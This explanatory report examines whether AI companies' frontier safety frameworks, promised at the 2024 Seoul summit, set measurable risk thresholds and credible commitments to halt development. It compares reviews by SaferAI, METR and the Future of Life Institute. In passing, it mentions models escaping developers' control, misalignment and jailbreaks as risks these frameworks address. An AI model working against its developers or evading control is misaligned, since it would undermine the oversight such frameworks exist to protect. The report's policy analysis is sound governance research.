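# Do AI Companies' Safety Frameworks Set Concrete Thresholds and Credible Commitments to Halt?

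## What did AI companies promise at the Seoul summit?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about the most capable AI models. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. It was the second international summit on AI safety, six months after the first at Bletchley Park in England. Both summits arose from concern that a sufficiently capable model might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or might escape its developers' control.

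Two of the promises matter most here. First, each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models, in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Second, each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below thresholds that the company itself had stated. The value of this second promise, the Seoul pledge, depends on whether an outsider could tell that a model had crossed a threshold and whether the company would then have to stop.

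### The text

The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, contains the key phrases. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the official document, has the full wording. The document lists eight numbered commitments, and the first five deal with risk.

In Commitment I, companies promise to assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work.

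In Commitment II, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to check whether a model has reached those thresholds or is getting close. They should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments, explain how they chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable.

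In Commitment III, companies promised to describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds. Examples include changing the model's behaviour and protecting its weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model.

Commitment IV contains the Seoul pledge, which has two parts. In the first, companies set out the processes they "intend to follow" when a model's risks reach a threshold, including going ahead only if the company assesses that the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards are in place) would stay below the threshold. The second part is firmer. "In the extreme", companies commit not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds.

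In Commitment V, companies promise to keep improving at the first four, which includes checking that safeguards still work and finding new ones when they do not. In the last three, they promise to assign responsibility inside the firm, report publicly on what they have done, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

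### How a safety framework works

A few companies already had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the commitments made there spread the practice to others. METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year.

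*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review from the nonprofit SaferAI, defines a framework as a corporate policy that outlines how the company manages risk and justifies why those practices keep risk acceptable. The core of a framework is a set of if-then pairs. The "if" is usually a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the company needs stronger safeguards. The "then" is a safeguard threshold, a stated level of protection the company must reach before work continues. SaferAI calls the measures behind these thresholds key risk indicators and key control indicators. Stelling and colleagues say a company that cannot reach the required protection should pause development or deployment until it can, and a promise to do so is a halt commitment.

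OpenAI's rules on biological weapons, which METR excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), make a simple example.

1. OpenAI evaluates the model. It might, for instance, compare how well novices plan laboratory work with the model and without it.
2. It compares the result with a threshold. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice, someone with only basic technical training in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.
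3. If the model is at High, OpenAI applies safeguards, which could mean training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and protecting its weights against theft.
4. If those safeguards do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk, OpenAI does not deploy the model. At a higher level, "Critical", where the model could for example enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans a release.

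The appeal of this design is that the developer commits to a response before the triggering condition is met, when it has no finished product waiting to launch and no rival's launch to respond to. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit lets outsiders see when a company later loosens its standards.

Capability thresholds are a proxy for harm, which a model's test scores don't directly measure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a more direct alternative, in which a company states how much risk is too much. It might say that the likelihood of cybercriminals using the system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold, but no test yields that likelihood directly, so somebody has to estimate it. The Seoul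 signatories could define thresholds using capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors, and nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain capability thresholds.

### What the pledge left open

In the OpenAI example, the company picks the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The Seoul text permits all of this, so two companies can set quite different thresholds for "intolerable" risk and both keep their commitments. Governments have a say in the thresholds only "as appropriate". At the close of the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but that plan was for governments and did not add a common threshold to the companies' document.

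The judgement of residual risk is more sensitive, because the company makes it when an unfavourable answer would hurt it most. The Oxford expert *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. It recommends that outsiders be able to verify thresholds and that governments be able to enforce them. The Seoul commitments partly meet this standard. A note at the end of the text states that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who would do this.

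The document does not define "in the extreme", and the grammar allows two readings. The phrase adds nothing if companies always apply the previous sentence, which limits further work to models whose residual risk stays below the thresholds, because they must then stop work on any model that remains above one. Alternatively, the phrase narrows the firm promise to an unspecified set of worst cases and leaves everything else to processes that companies merely "intend to follow". A UK government press release paraphrased the words as "in the most extreme circumstances", which leans towards the narrower reading. In the same press release, however, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed a commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until companies can make them safe.

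The pledge also has smaller gaps. Saying that a company "cannot" mitigate a risk could mean that it is unable to do so at all, or only that it is unable to do so before a planned launch. The text has no explicit provision for de-deployment, the withdrawal of a model already in use, although a company may discover a dangerous ability only after release. The pledge also covers only "frontier" models, which it defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer that trails the leaders could argue that its models are exempt.

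The companies also reserved the right to change their approach because the science was still developing. This was reasonable, since nobody in 2024 had a settled way to measure most of these abilities, and a company permanently tied to a poor test might stop harmless models and release dangerous ones. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said the company was particularly glad of the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". But a company can also use this freedom to raise a threshold as its models approach it, as long as it publishes an update explaining why.

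The document names no regulator, penalty or arbiter to enforce the commitments. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). At the earlier Bletchley summit, four developers had agreed to give government testers access to models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but thought that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. California and the European Union have since attached some legal duties to safety frameworks, but the 2026 newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that no independent body exists to settle a dispute over a company's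 compliance before a model is released.

AI companies have nevertheless continued to make voluntary pledges. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December, several developers agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" for responsible development, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

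### Who signed and who published

Nine of the original sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the UK government added four companies to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) reported that the four were Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, which brought the total to twenty. The page showed no later additions as of June 2026. Two prominent Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have never signed.

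Twelve of the twenty companies have published a framework. The table follows the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as of December 2025.

| What the signatory has published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A related document | IBM (a summary of its existing governance practices), Samsung (a framework for on-device AI) |
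| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

There is newer evidence for two of the six companies in the last row, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers developments up to 3 June 2026, still lists both as signatories without a framework, more than a year after the deadline. The other four are not among the nine companies it covers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Mistral's response to its failing grade, which was that the index penalises open models. Mistral releases its weights, so the businesses that use a model can build in whatever controls they need. This may be a fair complaint about the grading, but it does not explain the missing framework. The Seoul text has no exemption for open models, and checking a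 threshold before release is more important for them because a company cannot recall weights it has released.

A company could publish a framework without keeping everything it promised in Seoul. When the deadline passed in February 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the companies' documents with the Seoul text. The group reported in a press release that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least one part of their commitments (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025).

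The Seoul pledge covers both development and deployment. In December 2025, METR compared twelve frameworks and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six of the twenty signatories had included both in some form: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Even that count is generous, since METR recorded whether such conditions existed and did not rate how firm they were.

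The number also applies only to the versions METR read. For Anthropic, that was version 2.2, which the company replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. The policy has since reached version 3.4, the ninth version in METR's *Published company policies*. Any verdict on a framework therefore needs a date and a version number.

### Who checks the frameworks

Five organisations have done most of the outside analysis of the companies' frameworks. SaferAI, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes as a France-based risk management nonprofit, scores each framework against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. METR catalogues and compares the frameworks, and it has a stake in their success because it proposed the idea. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk,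 convenes a panel of outside experts who grade companies for its index twice a year. The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, is the research organisation where Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper on risk thresholds. The Midas Project tracks each of the signatories' promises in its Seoul Commitment Tracker.

The five verdicts are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, although its own panel assigns the grades.

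## How do reviewers judge whether a threshold is concrete and a promise to stop is credible?

Reviewers of a safety framework have little to go on besides the document itself, because they usually cannot see the company's full test results or its discussions about whether to release a model. METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute all work within this limit, but their methods differ enough that one can simply record that a promise exists while another gives the same promise a poor mark.

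### Three ways to read a framework

METR looks for nine elements in each framework, including capability thresholds, a timetable for evaluations, and conditions for halting. For each element, it quotes the relevant passages and lists the companies that have it, but it gives no scores. METR counts a halting condition if the company commits to stop when a dangerous capability emerges before the right safeguards can be in place. It checks this separately for deployment and development. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for halting development, and Cohere has neither.

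This kind of review is easy to check, but it can group promises of different strength together. METR counts both Microsoft and xAI as having a condition for halting deployment, although Microsoft writes that it "will pause" and xAI only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

In SaferAI's review, Stelling and colleagues try to capture that difference by scoring each company on each of 65 criteria for a good framework, using a scale of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A score of 0 means that the company does not mention the matter, 25% that it has made a start but gives few details, and 50% that it has a structured approach with important gaps. Two researchers assign the initial scores and two more check them for consistency. SaferAI publishes all 780 scores, each with the passages it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement.

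Under SaferAI's rules, "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Stelling and colleagues reason that a framework should settle a company's practices before a risk appears, so that outsiders can examine them in advance. Discretionary language makes a framework less useful for this because it leaves the company free not to act.

SaferAI also grades only the framework. Its 2024 ratings covered everything a company had published, including reports on individual models. It dropped these reports because they may record something the company did only once, whereas a framework is a standing commitment, and because large companies publish far more than small ones.

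The Future of Life Institute relies on expert judgement instead. Its staff collect evidence on each company into grading sheets, and a panel of seven academics and governance specialists awards letter grades from A to F in six domains, including safety frameworks. Reviewers grade only the domains they know. They judge companies against an absolute standard, not against each other, and decide for themselves how much each piece of evidence counts. The institute then averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

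A promise to halt therefore has no grade of its own in the index. Readers cannot tell whether each reviewer treated it as the most important part of a framework or barely considered it. But a panel can respond to things a checklist did not anticipate. In the summer 2026 edition, reviewers marked companies down for a "moving goalpost" on pause commitments, a pattern that reading a single document would not reveal.

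### What SaferAI's criteria ask for

SaferAI's method is the only one of the three that scores thresholds and halt commitments separately. Five items in its scheme relate to them. The shares in the last column are calculated from the weights in Stelling and colleagues' appendix.

| Item | What earns marks | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Risk tolerance | A stated maximum of acceptable risk in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity, with public or regulatory input | 8.75% |
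| 2.2.1 Capability thresholds | At least one threshold for each area, precise enough to test before release and ideally a number; attention to changes in the outside world | 4.9% |
| 2.2.2 Safeguard thresholds | A required level of protection against theft, against misuse and, for advanced models, against harmful actions by the model itself | 4.9% |
| 2.2.3 Pairing | A justification that meeting the safeguard threshold keeps residual risk within the tolerance | 3.25% |
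| 2.2.4 Halting | A policy to put development on hold if the company cannot meet the safeguard threshold | 3.25% |

Suppose a company will accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model causes $500 million of economic damage, a figure Stelling and colleagues use as an illustration. That is its risk tolerance. Its capability threshold might be a certain success rate on realistic hacking tasks. Its safeguard threshold might be that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions, succeed. The company then has to argue that a model with that level of hacking ability and those safeguards stays within its risk tolerance. It stops if it cannot get the jailbreak success rate below 1%.

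Item 2.2.1 of the scheme gives 45% of the marks for thresholds stated in words, 45% for thresholds stated in numbers, and 10% for attention to outside changes. A company that states its thresholds only in words can therefore get at most 55%, however careful the wording is.

Item 2.2.4 has a three-part checklist:

- For any pair of thresholds, the company commits to pause development, deployment or both if it cannot show that it has met the safeguard threshold, and to stay paused until it has sufficient controls.
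- It sets out a process for pausing before the risk becomes unacceptable, or a credible plan to develop one.
- It sets out a process for de-deployment.

Under this checklist, a company has to stop when it cannot show that its safeguards are good enough, even if nobody has shown that they are inadequate.

The halt policy is central to the Seoul pledge but has little weight in SaferAI's overall score. It makes up 20% of group 2.2, which makes up 65% of its dimension, which makes up a quarter of the overall score (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325). A company with no halt policy could adopt a perfect one and gain about three points out of 100. SaferAI's overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to which companies have promised to stop, and the score for the halt policy itself (item 2.2.4) is a better one.

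### Microsoft's promise to pause

Microsoft's halt commitment is a good test case because it is one sentence long and sounds firm. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft promises that if it identifies a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it "will pause development and deployment" until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". It made the same promise almost word for word in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary disclosure scheme that came out of the G7.

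How much this binds Microsoft depends on what triggers the pause, how that is measured, who decides, what has to stop, whether the company is required or only allowed to act, and when work can resume.

The strongest part of Microsoft's promise is that it "will" pause, with no "may" or "as appropriate" to soften it. An earlier passage makes a pause during a model's initial training optional, saying only that screening at that stage "allows for pause, review, and the application of mitigations as appropriate".

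The promise is broad too, covering both development and deployment. It is less clear what pausing development would involve. The sentence would allow Microsoft to stop work on the model in question and carry on with its successor. The company also does not describe how it would withdraw a model that customers already use.

The trigger is much weaker. Microsoft rates each model low, medium, high or critical on each dangerous ability it tracks. It applies safeguards to models rated high or critical, then evaluates them again, aiming to lower the rating to medium or low. Presumably, a risk is "sufficiently" mitigated once the model reaches one of those ratings. But the pause sentence does not mention the ratings, and a model still rated high after the second evaluation leads only to "further mitigation efforts". Microsoft sets no limit on how long those efforts can continue before it must conclude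 that it "cannot" mitigate the risk. SaferAI's checklist requires a company to pause if it cannot show that it is safe to go on, whereas Microsoft's sentence lets development continue until the company itself identifies a risk it cannot mitigate.

Deployment is better protected. Before a release, Microsoft staff have to make a case that the model poses low or medium risk, that its marginal benefits outweigh the residual risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow secure use. All three conditions are required, so on a plain reading Microsoft could not release a high-risk model just because it was very useful.

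Even there, an outsider would struggle to check the rating. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model is rated medium if it gives "some assistance" to an expert developing a known threat. It is rated high if it provides "a meaningful uplift" to an expert working on a novel threat, or to someone with, say, a science degree working on a known one. The descriptions of the people and the threats are fairly specific, but Microsoft does not define "meaningful". It also considers how much the model adds to tools already available, so the same test results could earn a lower rating after a rival releases a similar model. The framework has some hard numbers, but they determine which models get a closer look. In the 2025 version, for example, Microsoft screens any model whose initial training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

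Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility" while the science of evaluation is young. Stelling and colleagues reply that numbers need not be inflexible, and that a cautious numerical estimate may be less arbitrary than a verbal one until something better is available. Their argument is stronger for a promise to stop, because Microsoft could openly revise a published number as the science improved, but it can reinterpret "meaningful" without anyone outside noticing.

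The executives in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment. The company says that the framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight, and that employees can report concerns anonymously. It does not name anyone responsible for pausing development. It brings outside experts into its evaluations "as appropriate" but gives them no vote on whether to proceed.

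Microsoft's condition for resuming is sound in principle because it depends on better safeguards rather than on a date or a competitor's launch. A new evaluation with a rating of low or medium would presumably satisfy it, although Microsoft does not say so.

SaferAI gives the sentence 25%. Its assessors accept that Microsoft has made "a clear commitment" to pause development and deployment, but they want Microsoft to tie it to explicit safeguard thresholds, so that the decision to pause is unambiguous, and to develop a process for pausing. Elsewhere they call the trigger vague, which agrees with the reading above. The low mark is defensible, since Microsoft offers no process for pausing or de-deployment.

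The mark is harder to defend next to xAI's. SaferAI gives xAI 50% on the same item for saying that it "may" shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". SaferAI describes this commitment as heavily hedged. Perhaps xAI gains marks because shutting down a live system comes closer to de-deployment, but SaferAI still gave it twice the score despite ranking "will" above "may".

Microsoft's revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) keeps the promise to pause and the qualitative thresholds. It adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the list of dangers. It also adds risk modelling and open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers nobody has listed yet. SaferAI had given the earlier version 0% for both publishing risk models and open-ended red teaming, so Microsoft's total score could rise even though its promise to stop is no firmer.

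### How much weight the scores can bear

SaferAI's benchmark is very demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, and the industries it borrows from had decades to develop their practices. The best company scores 34% overall and the median is 18%. These scores partly reflect how young the field is.

Stelling and colleagues calculate a "peer ceiling" to separate what is hard from what companies have merely not done. This is the score a company would get if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. The ceiling is 75% for risk governance but only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that contains all the items on thresholds and halting. They suggest that some of the methods needed for risk analysis and evaluation may not exist yet.

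That is a reasonable excuse for some of the items, such as estimating the yearly probability of an AI-assisted attack, which may well require science that nobody has. But companies don't need new science to write "will" instead of "may", or to name the person who can stop a training run. A low score on risk tolerance is therefore more forgivable than a low score on halting, although a company can't set a precise trigger for a halt without something to measure.

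Scoring also takes judgement, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree about the boundary between a score of 25% and one of 50%. Their paper gives three different scores for G42's commitment to internal audits (10%, 25% and 50%) in different places. These are probably left over from successive rounds of scoring, but they are a reason not to read much into a difference of a few points.

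A more serious limitation is that SaferAI checks whether a commitment is present and how fully the company spells it out, but not whether the commitment is good. A company could define a capability threshold precisely, set it too high to catch a dangerous model before release, and still score well. A company with careful internal practices but a thin document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues respond that they chose practices that companies ought to make public. This seems right for halt commitments, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise they have never seen, but a high score is still evidence only about the company's document.

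G42's score needs separate treatment because SaferAI helped write the company's framework. SaferAI discloses this and publishes the passages behind its marks, so anyone can check them. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Even if the marking was fair, a company advised by the people who designed the test would probably do well on it. High marks also need caution for companies that are not at the frontier in general. These companies hold the top mark on 24 of the 65 criteria, but Stelling and colleagues suggest that they may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

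The Future of Life Institute's problem is that it campaigns on the subject it grades. One of its 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Another records whether the company filled in the institute's survey. Both belong to the information-sharing domain, so they can affect a company's overall grade but not its grade for safety frameworks. The outside panel helps, but the institute selects its members and compiles the evidence they read. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are truthful. Its index leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and G42.

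### Why SaferAI ranks Meta above Google DeepMind

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Other reviewers rank Google DeepMind above Meta. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute gives Google DeepMind a C overall and Meta a D+.

The reviewers disagree mostly because they look at different things. AI Lab Watch and the institute's overall grade consider a company's broader conduct, including its safety research and what it publishes about individual models. SaferAI reads only the framework, and Meta's is more explicit than Google DeepMind's on some points. Meta describes how it identifies the ways a model could lead to catastrophe, and commits to watching for new risks after release. Google DeepMind uses more discretionary language. For instance, it writes that its safety cases, the structured arguments that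 a model's risk is acceptable, "may be updated if deemed necessary".

Scope cannot be the whole explanation, though. The institute's panel gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C- even when it grades only their frameworks, using SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The panel could weight that evidence differently from SaferAI. It also graded later, on evidence up to June 2026, after both companies had updated their frameworks.

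Both gaps between Meta and Google DeepMind are small. One is a single point out of 100, and Stelling and colleagues' appendix puts Meta at 22%, which is also one point away from their other figure for Meta. The other gap is the smallest step on the grading scale. The two companies are about level on their frameworks alone, and their wider conduct separates them. Their halt commitments differ more than those totals suggest, because SaferAI gives Meta 50% on item 2.2.4 and Google DeepMind a lower score.

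## Do the frameworks say in measurable terms what is too dangerous and what is safe enough?

According to METR's December 2025 count, only three of the twelve published frameworks lack capability thresholds: Cohere's, Naver's and Nvidia's. The dangers that come up most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

Most companies have set some kind of threshold. Under the Seoul text, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed it, and the reviews are much less favourable on this point. Stelling and colleagues give the best company, OpenAI, 28% on the part of SaferAI's scheme that covers risk tolerances, thresholds and halting. Ten of the twelve companies score below 22%.

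Those scores come from the March 2026 version of the paper, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so individual marks may have changed. The general picture probably hasn't, because the Future of Life Institute, whose summer 2026 index covers newer versions of several frameworks, found that thresholds are still "rarely quantitative". The institute says this weakness has persisted since earlier editions and leaves the public unsure what evidence would make a company strengthen its safeguards.

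### How much harm is too much?

Every company scores below 25% on risk tolerance, and almost all score below 10%. Some describe the harm quite well, but none gives a probability for it.

Meta scores highest, at 22%. For each area of risk, it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. One is an AI system that breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. Another is "widespread economic damage" from long-running fraud and scams. Meta then describes scenarios that could lead to each outcome and the abilities a model would need. This is more concrete than most frameworks, but Meta doesn't specify how much damage counts as widespread. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 75% for describing the harms and 10% for combining severity with probability. The 10% is for expressing a hope that the field would get better at quantifying risks.

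OpenAI and xAI quantify the harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figures for malicious use are more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. It gives no such figures for loss of control.

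These thresholds differ widely. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe by xAI's definition but would fall short of severe harm by OpenAI's, and the two companies' financial thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic itself uses two thresholds. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while its separate Responsible Scaling Policy reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for extremes such as threats to human existence.

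Google DeepMind gets 10% for its description of harm. It says its thresholds mark a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define severe harm. The April 2026 version of its framework adds a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, and describes neither in detail. The version SaferAI read set no acceptable level of risk for misalignment (a model working against its developers), on the grounds that the misalignment thresholds were exploratory.

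The lack of a stated probability matters more than the differences in the scale of harm. OpenAI's definition is compatible with accepting a one-in-a-million chance per year of thousands of deaths or a one-in-ten chance, though OpenAI would presumably reject the latter. xAI comes closest to giving a probability, because its threshold refers to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of a hundred deaths, but "non-trivial" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

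A company that doesn't state how much risk it will tolerate still sets a tolerance implicitly when it decides that its safeguards are good enough. Stelling and colleagues object that outsiders then have nothing to examine. They found no company that documents how it arrived at an acceptable level of risk, and nearly all score zero for seeking outside guidance on that level. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain how they chose their thresholds and to take input from trusted outsiders.

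### How much help is "meaningful"?

Capability thresholds should be easier to define, since a company can test what a model does. Biological weapons are the fairest test case, because companies agree most about them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the frameworks of six of the industry body's members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It finds that, with slight variations, a model crosses the threshold when it significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have. Researchers call this extra help "uplift".

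Here are three of the thresholds, as they stood in May 2025.

| Company | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic ("CBRN-3") | People with a basic science or engineering background | Ability to "significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
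| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "Material uplift" that lets them "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon | Other publicly available research or tools |

The second column and most of the fourth are reasonably specific. Anthropic is more specific still, assuming that the attacker has funding and up to a year of time. But in the third column, which should give the size of the effect, each company uses an adjective instead of a measurable amount.

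If novices in a trial got 20% of the steps in a laboratory procedure right with ordinary resources and 30% right with the model, the gain would be ten percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. OpenAI and Anthropic could each say that the model had or hadn't crossed their threshold without contradicting their own wording. Amazon's threshold is firmer. The model would not cross it, because people who get 30% of the steps right can't reliably produce anything. But a model could also stay below Amazon's threshold while greatly improving many people's chances of making a weapon, as long as it didn't make any of them reliable at it.

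The word "meaningful" leaves open how large the effect must be, whose gains count, and whether novices have to do better on written tasks or in a laboratory. A small average gain might include a large gain for the most talented few, who are presumably the ones to worry about. The Frontier Model Forum points out that information alone may not get an attacker past practical obstacles such as finding a laboratory and dangerous materials.

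It acknowledges that, with "significant" undefined, developers must use their own judgement about how much uplift is acceptable, which makes companies hard to compare. It suggests that the industry might agree on a definition. METR quotes an example of the problem. OpenAI reported that some of its models, before it applied safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. An outsider can't tell how far such a model is from the threshold, because OpenAI has not said what result would put a model over it. In its evidence sheets, the Future of Life Institute found no clear link between the thresholds in OpenAI's framework and particular tests.

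The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people the model, withhold it from others, and compare how they do. According to the institute, none of the nine companies in its index ran such a trial on the flagship model it assessed. At least one of them, Anthropic, has done so before, in trials with novices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that METR mentions. Without a trial, a company has to infer what a novice could do from other evidence, such as the model's answers to biology questions, as well as judge how much uplift counts as meaningful.

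As the last column of the table shows, the companies disagree about the baseline for measuring uplift. OpenAI and Anthropic use a fixed year. Amazon compares its model with whatever is publicly available at the time, so the same model shows less uplift as public tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed year prevents this shift, which could hide a dangerous rise in what models can do. It also thinks a fixed year may become too inflexible as the wider risk changes, and it calls the choice of baseline an open question. But a fixed year is clearly better for deciding whether a company has crossed a threshold, because the threshold doesn't move.

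Google DeepMind has since dropped the word "significantly", along with some other detail. Version 3.0 of its framework sets the threshold at uplift that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This may be the best-structured threshold in any of the frameworks, because expected harm covers both likelihood and severity, as a risk tolerance should. But the threshold now depends on "severe", which is undefined, as much as it used to depend on "significantly".

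Stelling and colleagues give Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta their highest mark for thresholds stated in words, 50%, partly because these companies have several levels that trigger different responses. Google DeepMind got 25% because it had only one level in most areas. It has since added lower levels and early-warning markers. Eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less for thresholds stated in numbers. Meta's framework of April 2026 has numerical benchmarks for cyberattacks but discloses no performance threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A member of the Future of Life Institute's panel objected that these weapons are a severe threat.

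A threshold can also go out of date even if the model stays the same, because attackers may become more skilled or find cheaper ways to draw dangerous abilities out of it. Nine of the twelve companies score 10% or less on watching for such changes. Google DeepMind scores highest, at 50%, because it considers evidence from outside its model tests, including how much AI is speeding up its own research.

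### How much protection is enough?

A company needs safeguard thresholds for three problems: people may steal the model, they may misuse it, or the model itself may do harm. The frameworks are most precise about theft and least precise about the model's own behaviour.

Much of the frameworks' precision about theft comes from a scale of five security levels for model weights, published in 2024 by RAND, an American research organisation. Each level describes the attacker that the defences should probably be able to stop. Google DeepMind uses the scale to say how well it should protect models at each of its capability thresholds. The last column shows Google DeepMind's April 2026 version, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it.

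| RAND level | Attacker the defences should stop | Where Google DeepMind recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Models that give dangerous help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation ("SL2+") |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Models that accelerate AI research |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking units | Models that automate AI research |
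| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | |

These security levels are ranks, not measurements, and deciding what a level "should probably be able to stop" still takes judgement. But each level specifies a type of attacker, so a company can test its security by hiring people to imitate a criminal syndicate, for example, and seeing whether they get in. A requirement for "appropriate security" can't be tested this way because it specifies no attacker. Stelling and colleagues accordingly give Google DeepMind 50% for measurable security thresholds, and only one other company scores above zero.

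That mark may be generous. RAND also lists concrete measures that a company should have in place at each level, but Google DeepMind states that it is adopting RAND's goals and principles, not the measures, which an auditor could check most easily. Google DeepMind has therefore said which attackers it wants to keep out, but it still judges for itself whether it has done so.

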